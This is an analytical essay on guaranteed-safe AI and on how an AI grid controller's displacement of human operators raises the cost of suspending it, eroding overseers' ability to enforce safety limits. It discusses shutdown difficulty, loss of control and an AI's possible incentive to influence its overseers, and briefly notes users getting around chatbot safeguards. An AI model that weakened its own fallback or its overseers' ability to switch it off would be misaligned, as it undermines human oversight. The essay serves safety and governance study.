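# AI-fostered dependence and the rising cost of enforcing an AI system's safety limits

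## Guaranteed-safe AI and the people who set its limits

AI-fostered dependence occurs when an AI system's own actions increase reliance on it. A power company or hospital that hands a task to such a system can usually still do the task without it for a while. Over the years, staff leave or lose practice and the older software is retired, so switching the AI system off becomes more disruptive. This matters because many safety limits ultimately depend on somebody being able to switch the system off. The people responsible for a limit may give it up to avoid the disruption, even if everything they believe about the system is true.

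The problem can arise with any AI system that people depend on, but it is clearest in guaranteed-safe AI, where the limits are firmest. In this family of approaches, engineers prove that a system will keep to its limits, or at least mathematically bound the chance that it will not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

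Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing, which can reveal definite failures but shows little about the inputs testers did not try. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants ask for more than a clean test record. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI systems in comparable positions, with a stated bound on the chance of failure and the assumptions behind it in the open.

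In their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce that guarantee between them.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Formally, it is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) that takes a state of the world (from the set S) and an action of the system (from the set A) and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation (from the set O) and the next state of the world. It returns a set because modellers often cannot defend any single distribution. One distribution is enough for the throw of a fair die, but when nobody knows the odds (Knightian uncertainty), the modellers include every distribution they cannot rule out. They can model people in the same way, listing what a person might do without guessing how likely each act is.

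The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in terms of the world model's variables, of which effects are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such statements for narrow systems, for example that a drone must stay inside a given region. It is far harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person who follows it.

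The *verifier* is the component that proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. At level 9, the verifier gives a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. This standard is more attainable than it sounds because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and a few hundred lines of trusted code can check it.

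The definition also sets requirements for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible.

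### What the guarantee is relative to

The result is conditional. If the world behaves in one of the ways the world model allows, the system meets the specification, either with certainty or with at least the stated probability. The system can still fail to do what the user needs if the world model or the specification is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system satisfies an n-step specification relative to the model, then the system will satisfy that specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in ten thousand per step, the assurance falls to about 90 per cent over a thousand steps, even though the proof has no flaw. They therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations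 stop fitting the model, the guarantee no longer has a basis, and the operators should be able to disable the system.

The guarantee's dependence on the specification is easier to overlook. A proof that voltage stays within bounds does not cover electricity prices or the skills of the control-room staff. A better world model will not necessarily fill the gap, because the definition requires the model to cover only effects that bear on the specification, and modellers may leave out the rest.

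Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a fair answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model, but it helps less when the model omits an effect that nobody thought of.

### The research programme in 2026

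The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has turned the idea into a programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which frontier AI models would help people build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His first example was balancing electricity grids.

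The plan has since changed considerably. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18m part of the programme devoted to machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities he had intended to fund would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann has now succeeded him as director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. She also concedes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

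According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, £22m goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA has dropped a planned call for work on cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical equipment, but the page still lists grid balancing as one of several possible demonstrations. A related project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, concerns AI agents that coordinate flexible supply and demand at the edges of the grid. The group justifies the project by arguing that multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error to work together, lacks the safety guarantees that grid operators need before they will adopt it.

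In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) judges that guaranteeing the correctness of learned behaviour "remains fundamentally elusive". Current methods for verifying a system while it learns either need an accurate model of the safety aspects of its environment, need full knowledge of the dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. An AI controller that can balance a whole grid with a proof of safety is therefore still a research aim.

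ARIA wants to make AI safe to use in domains that now require a human in the loop. If it succeeds, the people who leave the loop will also stop practising the work. Ammann raises a related concern when she asks whether institutions can absorb the technology "without losing the channels" through which humans keep those institutions in line with human interests. She lists this question among the programme's open social challenges, separately from the mathematics.

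### The specifiers and their choices

People have to decide what the specification contains. In the original plan, Dalrymple gave this work to diverse groups of stakeholders, who would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each new deployment should go ahead. He also wanted tools for developing new specifications where the old ones had fallen short. The project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls for economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work on how such deliberation could govern the technology. These people matter more as the technology improves because, as Ammann points out, once AI systems produce the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to audit.

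The *specifiers* are the people who write, approve, enforce and revise the safety specification. They might be a regulator, a company's safety board and a team of engineers, and they may disagree with one another. Their specification usually contains several *limits*, each of which is a single safety constraint on the system, such as a rule that a human must approve a certain class of actions.

The specifiers can keep a limit as it is, tighten it so that it covers more actions or allows fewer exceptions, or relax it, even to the point of dropping it. They can also enforce it by suspending the system.

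Even a system that provably respects its limits may need to be suspended, because the proof is only as good as the world model. When monitoring shows that conditions have moved outside the model, suspension may be the specifiers' only way to be sure of a limit until engineers produce a new proof. The same happens if the specifiers tighten a limit and the current system cannot yet meet it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The specifiers would then face their choices on a regular schedule.

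### An invented grid

Suppose an AI system balances a regional electricity grid, keeping supply equal to demand at every moment. Human operators do this today. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes control rooms where operators watch thousands of data points and make split-second decisions about routing and generation, helped by automatic systems that follow fixed rules. Because the operators cannot see exactly how close they are to a blackout, they keep wide margins and run fossil-fuel plants in reserve even when renewable power is plentiful. Dalrymple reports that Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing. An AI system that read all the data at once could be safer and cheaper.

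In the invented case, the AI system decides how much each power station produces and when batteries charge. When supply falls short, the last resort is to cut off some customers so that the rest of the grid stays up, but the system may not do this without a human operator's approval. The specifiers can suspend the system and hand control back to trained operators, who balance the grid by the older methods.

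Those operators are the *fallback*, whatever would do the work if the system were unavailable or restricted. In other settings the fallback might be older software or a rival system. A fallback differs from the backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues want every safety-critical system to have. They point out that nobody can safely disable the controller of a self-driving car in motion, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the car to a safe state first. A grid needs the same protection in the first minutes after a suspension, but it also needs operators to run it for as long as the suspension lasts.

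The approval rule is easy for a verifier to check. Formally, it requires that whenever the system disconnects a customer, an operator has approved that disconnection. The rule relates the system's inputs (approvals) to its outputs (commands), so checking it requires almost no model of the outside world. A rule about voltage is much harder to check because voltage depends on the weather, demand and the state of the equipment. We can therefore suppose that the proof of the approval rule is perfect and that the system never disconnects a customer without approval.

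### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows how the limit could still come under strain. Each node is a variable, something that could have taken a different value. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. A directed path is a route that follows the direction of the arrows.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an AI system that chooses posts for a user and aims for clicks. In the paper's diagram of this system, one arrow runs from the posts straight to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. A second path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks. The designers accept the direct route but do not want the system to earn clicks by changing opinions, and the diagram lets them identify the exact path they object to.

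For the grid, the chain that matters has four nodes:

system's actions → state of the fallback → enforcement cost → specifiers' next decision

The first arrow is there because the system's actions determine how much balancing the operators still do, and therefore how well they stay in practice. The second leads to the *enforcement cost*, which is what the specifiers and others lose if the specifiers keep the limit, tighten it or back it by suspending the system, compared with letting the system run without the limit. They lose more from a suspension if the operators who take over the grid are out of practice. The last arrow is what Everitt and colleagues call an information link, an arrow into a decision that shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Here, the specifiers learn the enforcement cost, possibly quite accurately.

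Setting the first node to another value and following the arrows shows what would happen if the system acted differently. If the system left one shift a week to the operators, for example, only things downstream of its actions could change. These diagrams contain no loops, so they show the effect of the specifiers' decision on the system's later conduct by adding a new copy of the chain for each review.

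The arrows show that an influence is possible, but not how large it is. The path also doesn't imply that the system is trying to influence the specifiers. The system would have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive only if the path continued to something that its training rewards. A grid controller that learned only to balance the grid at low cost could weaken its own fallback without any such incentive.

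Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that expense tempts people to disregard safety measures. They mean the cost of verification, which they expect to fall for each new system once good specifications and proof methods exist. The cost of enforcement, however, can rise with every year of smooth operation. At such a review, the specifiers could have a valid proof and an unbroken record of approvals, while few of the operators who once ran the grid by hand are still in practice. The limit may then be dropped because enforcing it has become too expensive, even though the system has never broken it. Can a safety specification count that as a violation?

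## What dependence is and how it raises the cost of a limit

A specification can rule out dependence only if it defines the word, which people use loosely. Dependence can mean that something matters a great deal, as a power station does to a town that needs electricity, or that something is hard to replace, as a chief engineer is when nobody else understands the factory's machines. A definition for safety limits has to separate these meanings, because an AI system can come to matter more by becoming good at its work, and nobody wants to forbid that.

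### Value and alternatives

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) combines both ideas in a sociological theory of power. In this theory, one party depends more on another the more it has invested in goals that the other helps it reach, and less the more easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to be determined by observation. He also considered how difficult or expensive each alternative would be to use. For example, an employee who could take another job close to home depends less on their current employer than one who would have to travel far for another job.

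Dependence gives the other party power, which Emerson defined as the amount of resistance it could overcome. If A depends on B, then

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B has this power even when B does not use it, and it becomes visible only when B demands something that A would rather refuse. An AI system that balances a grid may never demand anything. The specifiers' resistance can still give way, because they weigh what they would lose by enforcing a limit whether or not anybody presses them. Emerson's two variables therefore apply to the grid, but his account of how power becomes visible does not.

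He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, and dependence on software works the same way. A region whose operators have all left could depend heavily on a grid controller, while a neighbouring region that runs a rival product alongside the same controller could hardly depend on it at all.

Emerson also wrote that the weaker party can change its own values so that giving in hurts less. He called this cost reduction, and it leaves the party just as exposed to the next demand. The party can instead change the relation itself, by caring less about the goal or by finding other ways to reach it. Specifiers who persuade themselves that human approval was never very important only reduce their own discomfort. If they retrain operators, they become less dependent on the system in every later decision.

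In Emerson's sense, the specifiers' dependence rises both when the system improves and when the alternatives decay. A safety limit needs a narrower notion. *Dependence*, for this purpose, is the part of the enforcement cost that exists because the fallback is missing or has decayed. To find it, hold the system as it is today and compare two costs:

dependence = cost with the actual fallback − cost with an intact fallback

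For the grid, "intact" can mean the fallback as it was when the AI system took over. An improvement in the AI system raises both costs, but only the extra cost caused by the fallback's decay counts as dependence.

This kind of dependence can arise without anyone making a mistake. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use *overreliance* for single failures of judgement, such as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and *overdependence* for a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Overdependence can ruin a fallback, but so can retirement. If skilled operators retire at 65 and the company hires no successors, the region becomes dependent on the system even though nobody trusted it too much.

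Ibrahim and colleagues also mention the argument that losing a narrow skill, such as fast mental arithmetic, is less worrying when the tool that replaces it is highly reliable. This works for calculators because nobody plans to take them away, but the specifiers may one day have to suspend an AI system, and its users would then lose the tool however reliable it had been.

### Service lost, the cost of moving and damage to others

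When the specifiers suspend a system, the loss has three parts. One is *service lost*, which is whatever the system would have done better than the fallback during the suspension. On the grid, this is mainly the extra money operators spend on wide margins and reserve plants.

The *cost of moving* is what it takes to get the fallback running. Economists call this a switching cost, meaning the money, time and retraining a customer needs to change supplier, apart from the new supplier's price or quality. It can keep a customer with a supplier even when the alternative would be just as good once in place. The customer bears this cost at each changeover, whereas the cost of lost service builds up week by week. A single four-week suspension of the grid controller would therefore cost less than four separate one-week suspensions.

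*Damage to third parties* is harm to people who neither run the system nor set its limits. It is central to Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Some, such as speed or redundant copies, make the shutdown hard to carry out. With dependence, people can still shut the system down, but doing so causes damage. Sourbut observes that when people call a bank too big to fail, they usually mean that its failure would cause substantial collateral damage because so many other valuable things depend on it.

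Collateral damage discourages the people who want to unplug the system, and it also creates opponents. Anyone who values what would be harmed, as a livelihood or perhaps only as a comfort, has some reason to resist. Sourbut therefore asks who "we" are when we talk about unplugging the system. In the grid example, a regulator may want to suspend the system while the grid company objects, and hospitals and factories want whichever option keeps their power on. He points to climate policy, where affected interests have made agreement hard even though the case for action is relatively clear.

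With AI, he expects the earliest resistance to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. Few people will grow fond of a grid controller, but if people treat a chatbot as a friend, much of the cost of suspending it could be grief. That grief would not fit under any of the three headings, though ministers would certainly hear about it.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

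The specifiers can compare the enforcement cost with the danger by a simple rule:

suspend if p × H > C

Here H is the size of the harm, p is how much a suspension lowers the probability of that harm, and C is the enforcement cost. If inexperienced operators might cause blackouts of their own, that risk belongs in C, and the specifiers should not also subtract it from p.

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose monitoring shows the grid moving outside the conditions that the world model covers. The specifiers judge that the system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1bn blackout in the next four weeks, and that suspending it would remove the danger. The suspension is worth 0.02 × $1bn, or $20m.

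In the system's first year, 40 trained operators are ready to take over and a four-week suspension costs $2m, so the specifiers suspend the system. Three years later they receive the same warning, with the same 2 per cent and the same $1bn, but only 7 trained operators are left and a suspension costs $90m, so they let the system run.

They judge the danger as they did before, and they are also right that a suspension now costs more. A suspension is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is at least the cost of suspending divided by the size of the harm. This threshold has risen from 0.2 per cent to 9 per cent, so the 2 per cent risk, once ten times the threshold, is now well below it.

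The middle column of the table shows what the suspension would have cost in year three if all 40 operators had stayed in practice. We need this figure to see how much of the rise is due to dependence.

| Illustrative cost of a four-week suspension ($m) | Year 0, 40 operators | Year 3, if all 40 had stayed in practice | Year 3, 7 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service lost | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| Cost of moving to the fallback | 1 | 1 | 20 |
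| Damage to third parties | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| Threshold probability | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

Only the system changes between the left and middle columns. It now saves more money each week than it did at first, so going without it for four weeks costs $8m more, even with a full control room. Only the fallback changes between the middle and right columns. Seven operators must run the grid with very wide margins, the company has to call people out of retirement and train others in a hurry, and some customers lose power. This adds $80m. The total rise is $88m, of which only the $80m from the lost fallback counts as dependence.

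The better system alone would have raised the threshold to 1 per cent, so the specifiers would still have suspended it at a risk of 2 per cent. Dependence changes their decision only when the risk is between 1 and 9 per cent. With or without dependence, they would let the system run at lower risks and suspend it at higher ones.

In the year-three review, the specifiers are right not to pay $90m to avoid an expected loss of $20m. The damage happened earlier, when they lost the fallback. With an intact fallback, they could have paid $10m to avoid that expected loss. Without it, they bear the $20m, so the missing operators have cost them $10m even though no suspension takes place, and even if no accident ever occurs. At a risk of 9 per cent or more, the same calculation puts the loss at the full $80m.

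Specifiers seldom know the probability of a real danger to the nearest percentage point, as the rule requires, and a warning that conditions have left the world model gives them little information about how bad things will get. With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, they can suspend on a suspicion and investigate afterwards. If the threshold is 9 per cent, they need good evidence that the probability of danger is close to one in ten before they act, but the model that might supply this evidence no longer fits. Cautious specifiers may give extra weight to a catastrophe and suspend somewhat sooner than the rule requires, which lowers both thresholds but leaves the gap between them.

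Tightening a limit incurs the same cost if the specifiers must suspend the system while engineers work on a new proof. If the proof takes four weeks, a change that once added $2m in engineering costs now adds $90m. Even keeping an existing limit becomes harder if everyone knows that nobody will pay to enforce it.

The totals in the table combine losses that fall on different people, so Sourbut's question matters here. In year three, the company bears $45m in lost service and moving costs, and customers bear the other $45m. A large blackout would mostly hurt customers. If the company expected to pay less than a tenth of the blackout's $1bn cost, it would value the suspension at less than $2m. It would therefore object even in year zero, when the region as a whole gains ten times what it spends. Members of a safety board who represent different parties can therefore disagree about a suspension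 even if they agree on all the facts.

### What people can still do when the AI goes away

The example of the invented grid assumes that operators fall out of practice, but evidence from real workplaces is sparse. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a machine. Medicine has slightly more evidence, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

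That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors judge the quality of their work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

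The comparison has no control group, and each period lasted only about three months. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal effects, longer trends or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for both. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

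These doctors may not have lost a skill, either. After the software arrived, they still did nearly half the examinations in the data without it, so they were getting plenty of unaided practice. Three months also seems a short time for a veteran to forget how to spot an adenoma. Perhaps they searched less attentively once they were used to the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues themselves write of a negative effect on doctors' behaviour. The distinction matters for the cost of a suspension, because doctors may need only days to correct a lapse of attention but years to regain a lost skill.

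A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline after the software was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the software, with it and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent across the three phases, with no significant change. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last phase was indistinguishable from the first.

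The Norwegian trial also lacked a control group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. The software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it. Still, the trial was larger than the Polish study and was designed in advance to look for the effect. Yuichi Mori is an author of both, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on further colonoscopy research by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring. These findings suggest that experts who keep doing a task with AI assistance may lose little or no skill over some months.

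The AI system does the grid operators' work instead of helping them with it, so airline pilots are a closer comparison. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots who flew mostly on autopilot kept their manual skills well. Their mental skills had declined more, and between 38 and 44 per cent of the pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator. If this carries over to control rooms, retired operators might still know every switch but be slow to see which part of the grid is about to fail. Park and colleagues treat the failure rate as a measure of lost ability, which is sound only if nearly all the pilots could once have passed.

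A fallback also depends on newcomers learning the skill, which AI can prevent. Park and colleagues report an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions and then sat an exam without it. Those with unrestricted access scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld answers removed the deficit, which suggests that the design of the system makes a large difference. The students with unrestricted access were still learning the material, so it is more natural to say that they had never mastered it than to call the result forgetting, as Park and colleagues do. Either way, trainees at a grid company who watch an AI system solve every problem will not be able to replace the operators who retire.

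Other people refuse to work without AI, although no one has shown that their skills have declined. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, discovered this by accident while studying software developers. In its experiments, developers choose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In a study that began in August 2025, METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants because more developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

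METR judged that these refusals ruined the experiment as a measure of productivity, but they are informative about the cost of enforcing a limit. METR offered people $50 an hour to accept a limit on their use of AI, and some thought this was too little. Part of the reluctance came from the pay, which had been $150 an hour in the earlier study. METR believes the main reason was that developers now expect AI to speed them up more. It did not test whether anyone's unaided work had deteriorated. This evidence suggests that the developers stood to lose a service, but gives no sign that their own skills, which they would fall back on without AI, had declined.

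Their estimate of that service may also have been too high. METR's earlier study found that AI made experienced developers about 19 per cent slower, and that developers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Specifiers can make the same mistake. If they overestimate the losses from a suspension, they may abandon a limit that a more accurate estimate alone would have led them to keep.

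In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. Users lost a convenience, but the service had been public for only four months, so few can have forgotten how to work without it. The same ban after several years of daily use would be a much better test of dependence.

These studies make it plausible that people who hand over a task completely, or who never learn it, cannot do it themselves at short notice. None of them estimates the cost of rebuilding a fallback, and the $80m in the grid example is invented.

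### Controllers who see the danger and do not act

Safety engineers can use a hazard analysis called STPA to examine why someone who could have prevented an accident did not. It is based on STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. In this model, a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback from sensors, and has to keep the process within its safety constraints. Engineers using STPA work backwards from a dangerous state to the commands that would allow it if given or withheld, and then to the reasons a controller might give or withhold them.

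Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this method to human controllers of systems that contain AI. In one of their scenarios, which matches the grid in year three, the controllers recognise that they should take the system offline or restrict it but are unwilling to because they depend on it.

The analysis describes four forms of this dependency. Economic dependency arises when an organisation relies on the system for revenue or competitive advantage, and operational dependency arises when shutting the system down would disrupt critical services. Political dependency arises when powerful people who have invested in AI resist constraints that would reduce their returns. Psychological dependency arises when decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project become reluctant to admit that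 it has problems.

The economic and operational forms correspond closely to the parts of the enforcement cost. Under the political form, enforcement can also harm the specifiers personally, which the table leaves out. A regulator might lose her budget or her job over a suspension that would benefit the region, so she might decide against it even when the risk is well above the region's threshold.

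Psychological dependence, in which someone cannot admit that a system has problems, leaves that person with an inaccurate picture of the system. The other three forms can affect people whose picture is accurate. STPA distinguishes a controller's picture of the process from how the controller uses that picture to choose commands. Barrett and colleagues place all four forms under the choice of commands, but the psychological form belongs at least partly under mistaken beliefs.

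STPA also covers commands that come too late or end too soon. These cases matter because specifiers rarely have to choose between fully enforcing a limit and abandoning it. Faced with a $90m bill, they might suspend the controller for one week instead of four, or wait for mild weather, when demand is low. They would then have enforced the limit on paper, but the engineers would have had only a quarter of the time they needed, or the dangerous period would already have passed.

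The analysis identifies possible routes to an accident but does not estimate how often they occur. Barrett and colleagues call their table of causes preliminary, and they test it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chat messages for bomb threats. In that case, the controllers keep using the agent's output after it has made errors, and its systematic faults go uncorrected. The study also leaves out the layers of management and regulation above the immediate controller, which would include many specifiers. It attributes the dependency to the "high value of AI", which does not distinguish the $8m from the $80m. Engineers who accepted that explanation might try to make the system less valuable when they should be maintaining the fallback.

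Another scenario in the same analysis is easy to confuse with dependency. After a long period without accidents, people relax a limit because they mistake good luck for proof that it was unnecessary. An outsider who saw a safety board drop its approval rule after three years without an accident could not tell whether the board had misjudged the danger, or understood it but could no longer enforce the rule because of dependence on the AI system. Better evidence about the danger would help only in the first case.

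## How pressure through circumstances differs from persuasion, bribery and threats

*Pressure through circumstances* is influence that works by changing what a person's options cost, not what the person believes about them. A safety board is under this kind of pressure when it gives way because nobody can run the grid by hand. The board does learn that a suspension now costs $90m instead of $2m, but it believes this because it is true, so there may be no false belief for better evidence to correct.

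Most institutions already have rules against lying to officials, bribing them or threatening them, but none of these rules quite covers pressure through circumstances.

### Beliefs, options and costs

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence a decision: changing a person's options, or changing how the person understands them. In its example, a car dealer wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission. She can also offer overtime pay or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. The argument changes how the staff understand the late shift, while the pay and the threat change what they get for accepting or refusing it.

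Susser and colleagues count both the argument and the overtime pay as persuasion, because both are open and leave the staff free to refuse. The threat is coercion if it leaves them no acceptable alternative. They define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Deception, which causes false beliefs, is nearly always manipulation, but a manipulator can also use the truth. In one of their examples, friends want someone to drink less, so they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where that person is likely to see them.

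Pressure through circumstances changes people's options, as overtime pay and dismissal do. However, Susser and colleagues define influence as an attempt to change what someone would otherwise do. Operators can fall out of practice without anyone attempting this, so the resulting pressure need not count as influence. It is not a nudge either, because a nudge steers people by how it presents their choices, without significantly changing their economic incentives, and the specifiers' incentives have changed by $88m.

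| Form of influence | What changes | Must the influencer communicate? | Would the target object on learning of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | Beliefs, through reasons the target can examine | Yes | No |
| Deception | Beliefs, which become false | Usually, though hiding evidence can be enough | Yes |
| Manipulation | Beliefs, desires, emotions or habits, by hidden means | No | Yes |
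| Offer | Options: agreeing brings a new benefit | Yes | The target already knows and seldom objects; if the offer is a bribe, the public objects |
| Threat | Options: refusing brings a new cost | Yes | The target already knows, and objects |
| Pressure through circumstances | The cost of options the target already had | No | It depends on how the cost arose |

People who discover they were manipulated feel played, according to Susser and colleagues, and may not fully understand why they acted as they did. People who gave in to coercion can easily explain that they had no choice. The specifiers in year three would give the same explanation, but they might not be able to name anyone who had forced them.

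Discovering pressure through circumstances also helps specifiers less than discovering manipulation or a bluff. Once people notice a manipulation, they can weigh it like any other consideration, and a bluff fails when somebody calls it. But learning why they have only 7 trained operators doesn't give specifiers any more of them. A rule requiring AI developers to disclose every attempt at influence would therefore help against manipulation but barely weaken this pressure.

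A bribe gives officials a private reason for a decision they owe to the public. A regulator can refuse the money and decide as if nobody had offered it, but she cannot set aside the harm that suspending an AI system would do to hospitals that depend on it, because weighing that harm is part of her job. Specifiers who would never take a bribe are therefore no better protected against pressure through circumstances, and the most conscientious may feel it most.

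### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern work on coercion largely starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his conditions, P coerces Q into not doing A if P aims to stop Q from doing A, P credibly tells Q that P will respond to A in a way that makes it less attractive than holding back, and Q holds back at least partly to avoid that response. If A is suspending the grid controller, the specifiers do hold back to avoid the consequences. But the controller has not told them that it would respond to a suspension, and it may not have been aiming at anything.

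Threats and offers have the same logical form, since both attach one outcome to agreeing and another to refusing. Nozick separated them by comparing the outcomes with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber's victim who refuses to pay ends up worse off than she normally would be, while a customer who refuses to pay a travel agent gets no holiday but is no worse off than before.

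*Coercive Offers* discusses a formal version of this test by Hillel Steiner. Let *a* be how desirable the outcome is for the target who complies, *b* how desirable it is for the target who refuses, and *n* how desirable things would have been without the proposal. Then

offer: a > b = n

threat: n > a > b

*Coercive Offers* objects that some offers are worse to accept than to refuse, so *a* need not exceed *b*. The ordering for threats is still a helpful way to look at the grid.

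Nobody has made a proposal about the grid, so *n* as Steiner defines it does not apply. But *n* can instead stand for the outcome the specifiers could have had with an intact fallback. In the illustrative figures for year three, suspending the system would then have cost them $10m (*n* = −10, in millions of dollars). Letting it run costs them an expected $20m (*a* = −20), and suspending it with the fallback they actually have costs $90m (*b* = −90). These values have the ordering of a threat, so the specifiers are in the position that a successful threat would have put them in, although nobody has threatened them.

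An improvement in the AI system works more like an offer. It makes running the system more attractive, but people who suspend it are no worse off than if they had suspended it in year zero. Suspension costs $8m more only because they now have more to give up.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, which can be either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him in exchange for a task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline in which he isn't beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

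In another of Nozick's cases, described in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers*, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable task. Nozick takes the usual course of events as the baseline, so he counts the demand as a threat to withhold the usual sale. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, replies that the supplier has only changed the terms of an offer, as a baker does by raising the price of bread.

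A grid can run into both problems. After three years, customers may regard the AI system's cheap electricity as normal and see any suspension as a harm, however well the region managed before. And if companies usually lose their manual skills when they automate, losing the operators is normal too, so by that baseline nobody is worse off. To object to that loss, we need a baseline based on entitlement, by which the region *should* still have had a working fallback.

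Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) set the standard for later work, uses a baseline of this kind. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and as coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. If the grid company's licence required it to keep 40 practised operators, the specifiers would clearly be entitled to a fallback. Without that requirement, they would have to argue that they were owed one anyway, and the company could reasonably disagree.

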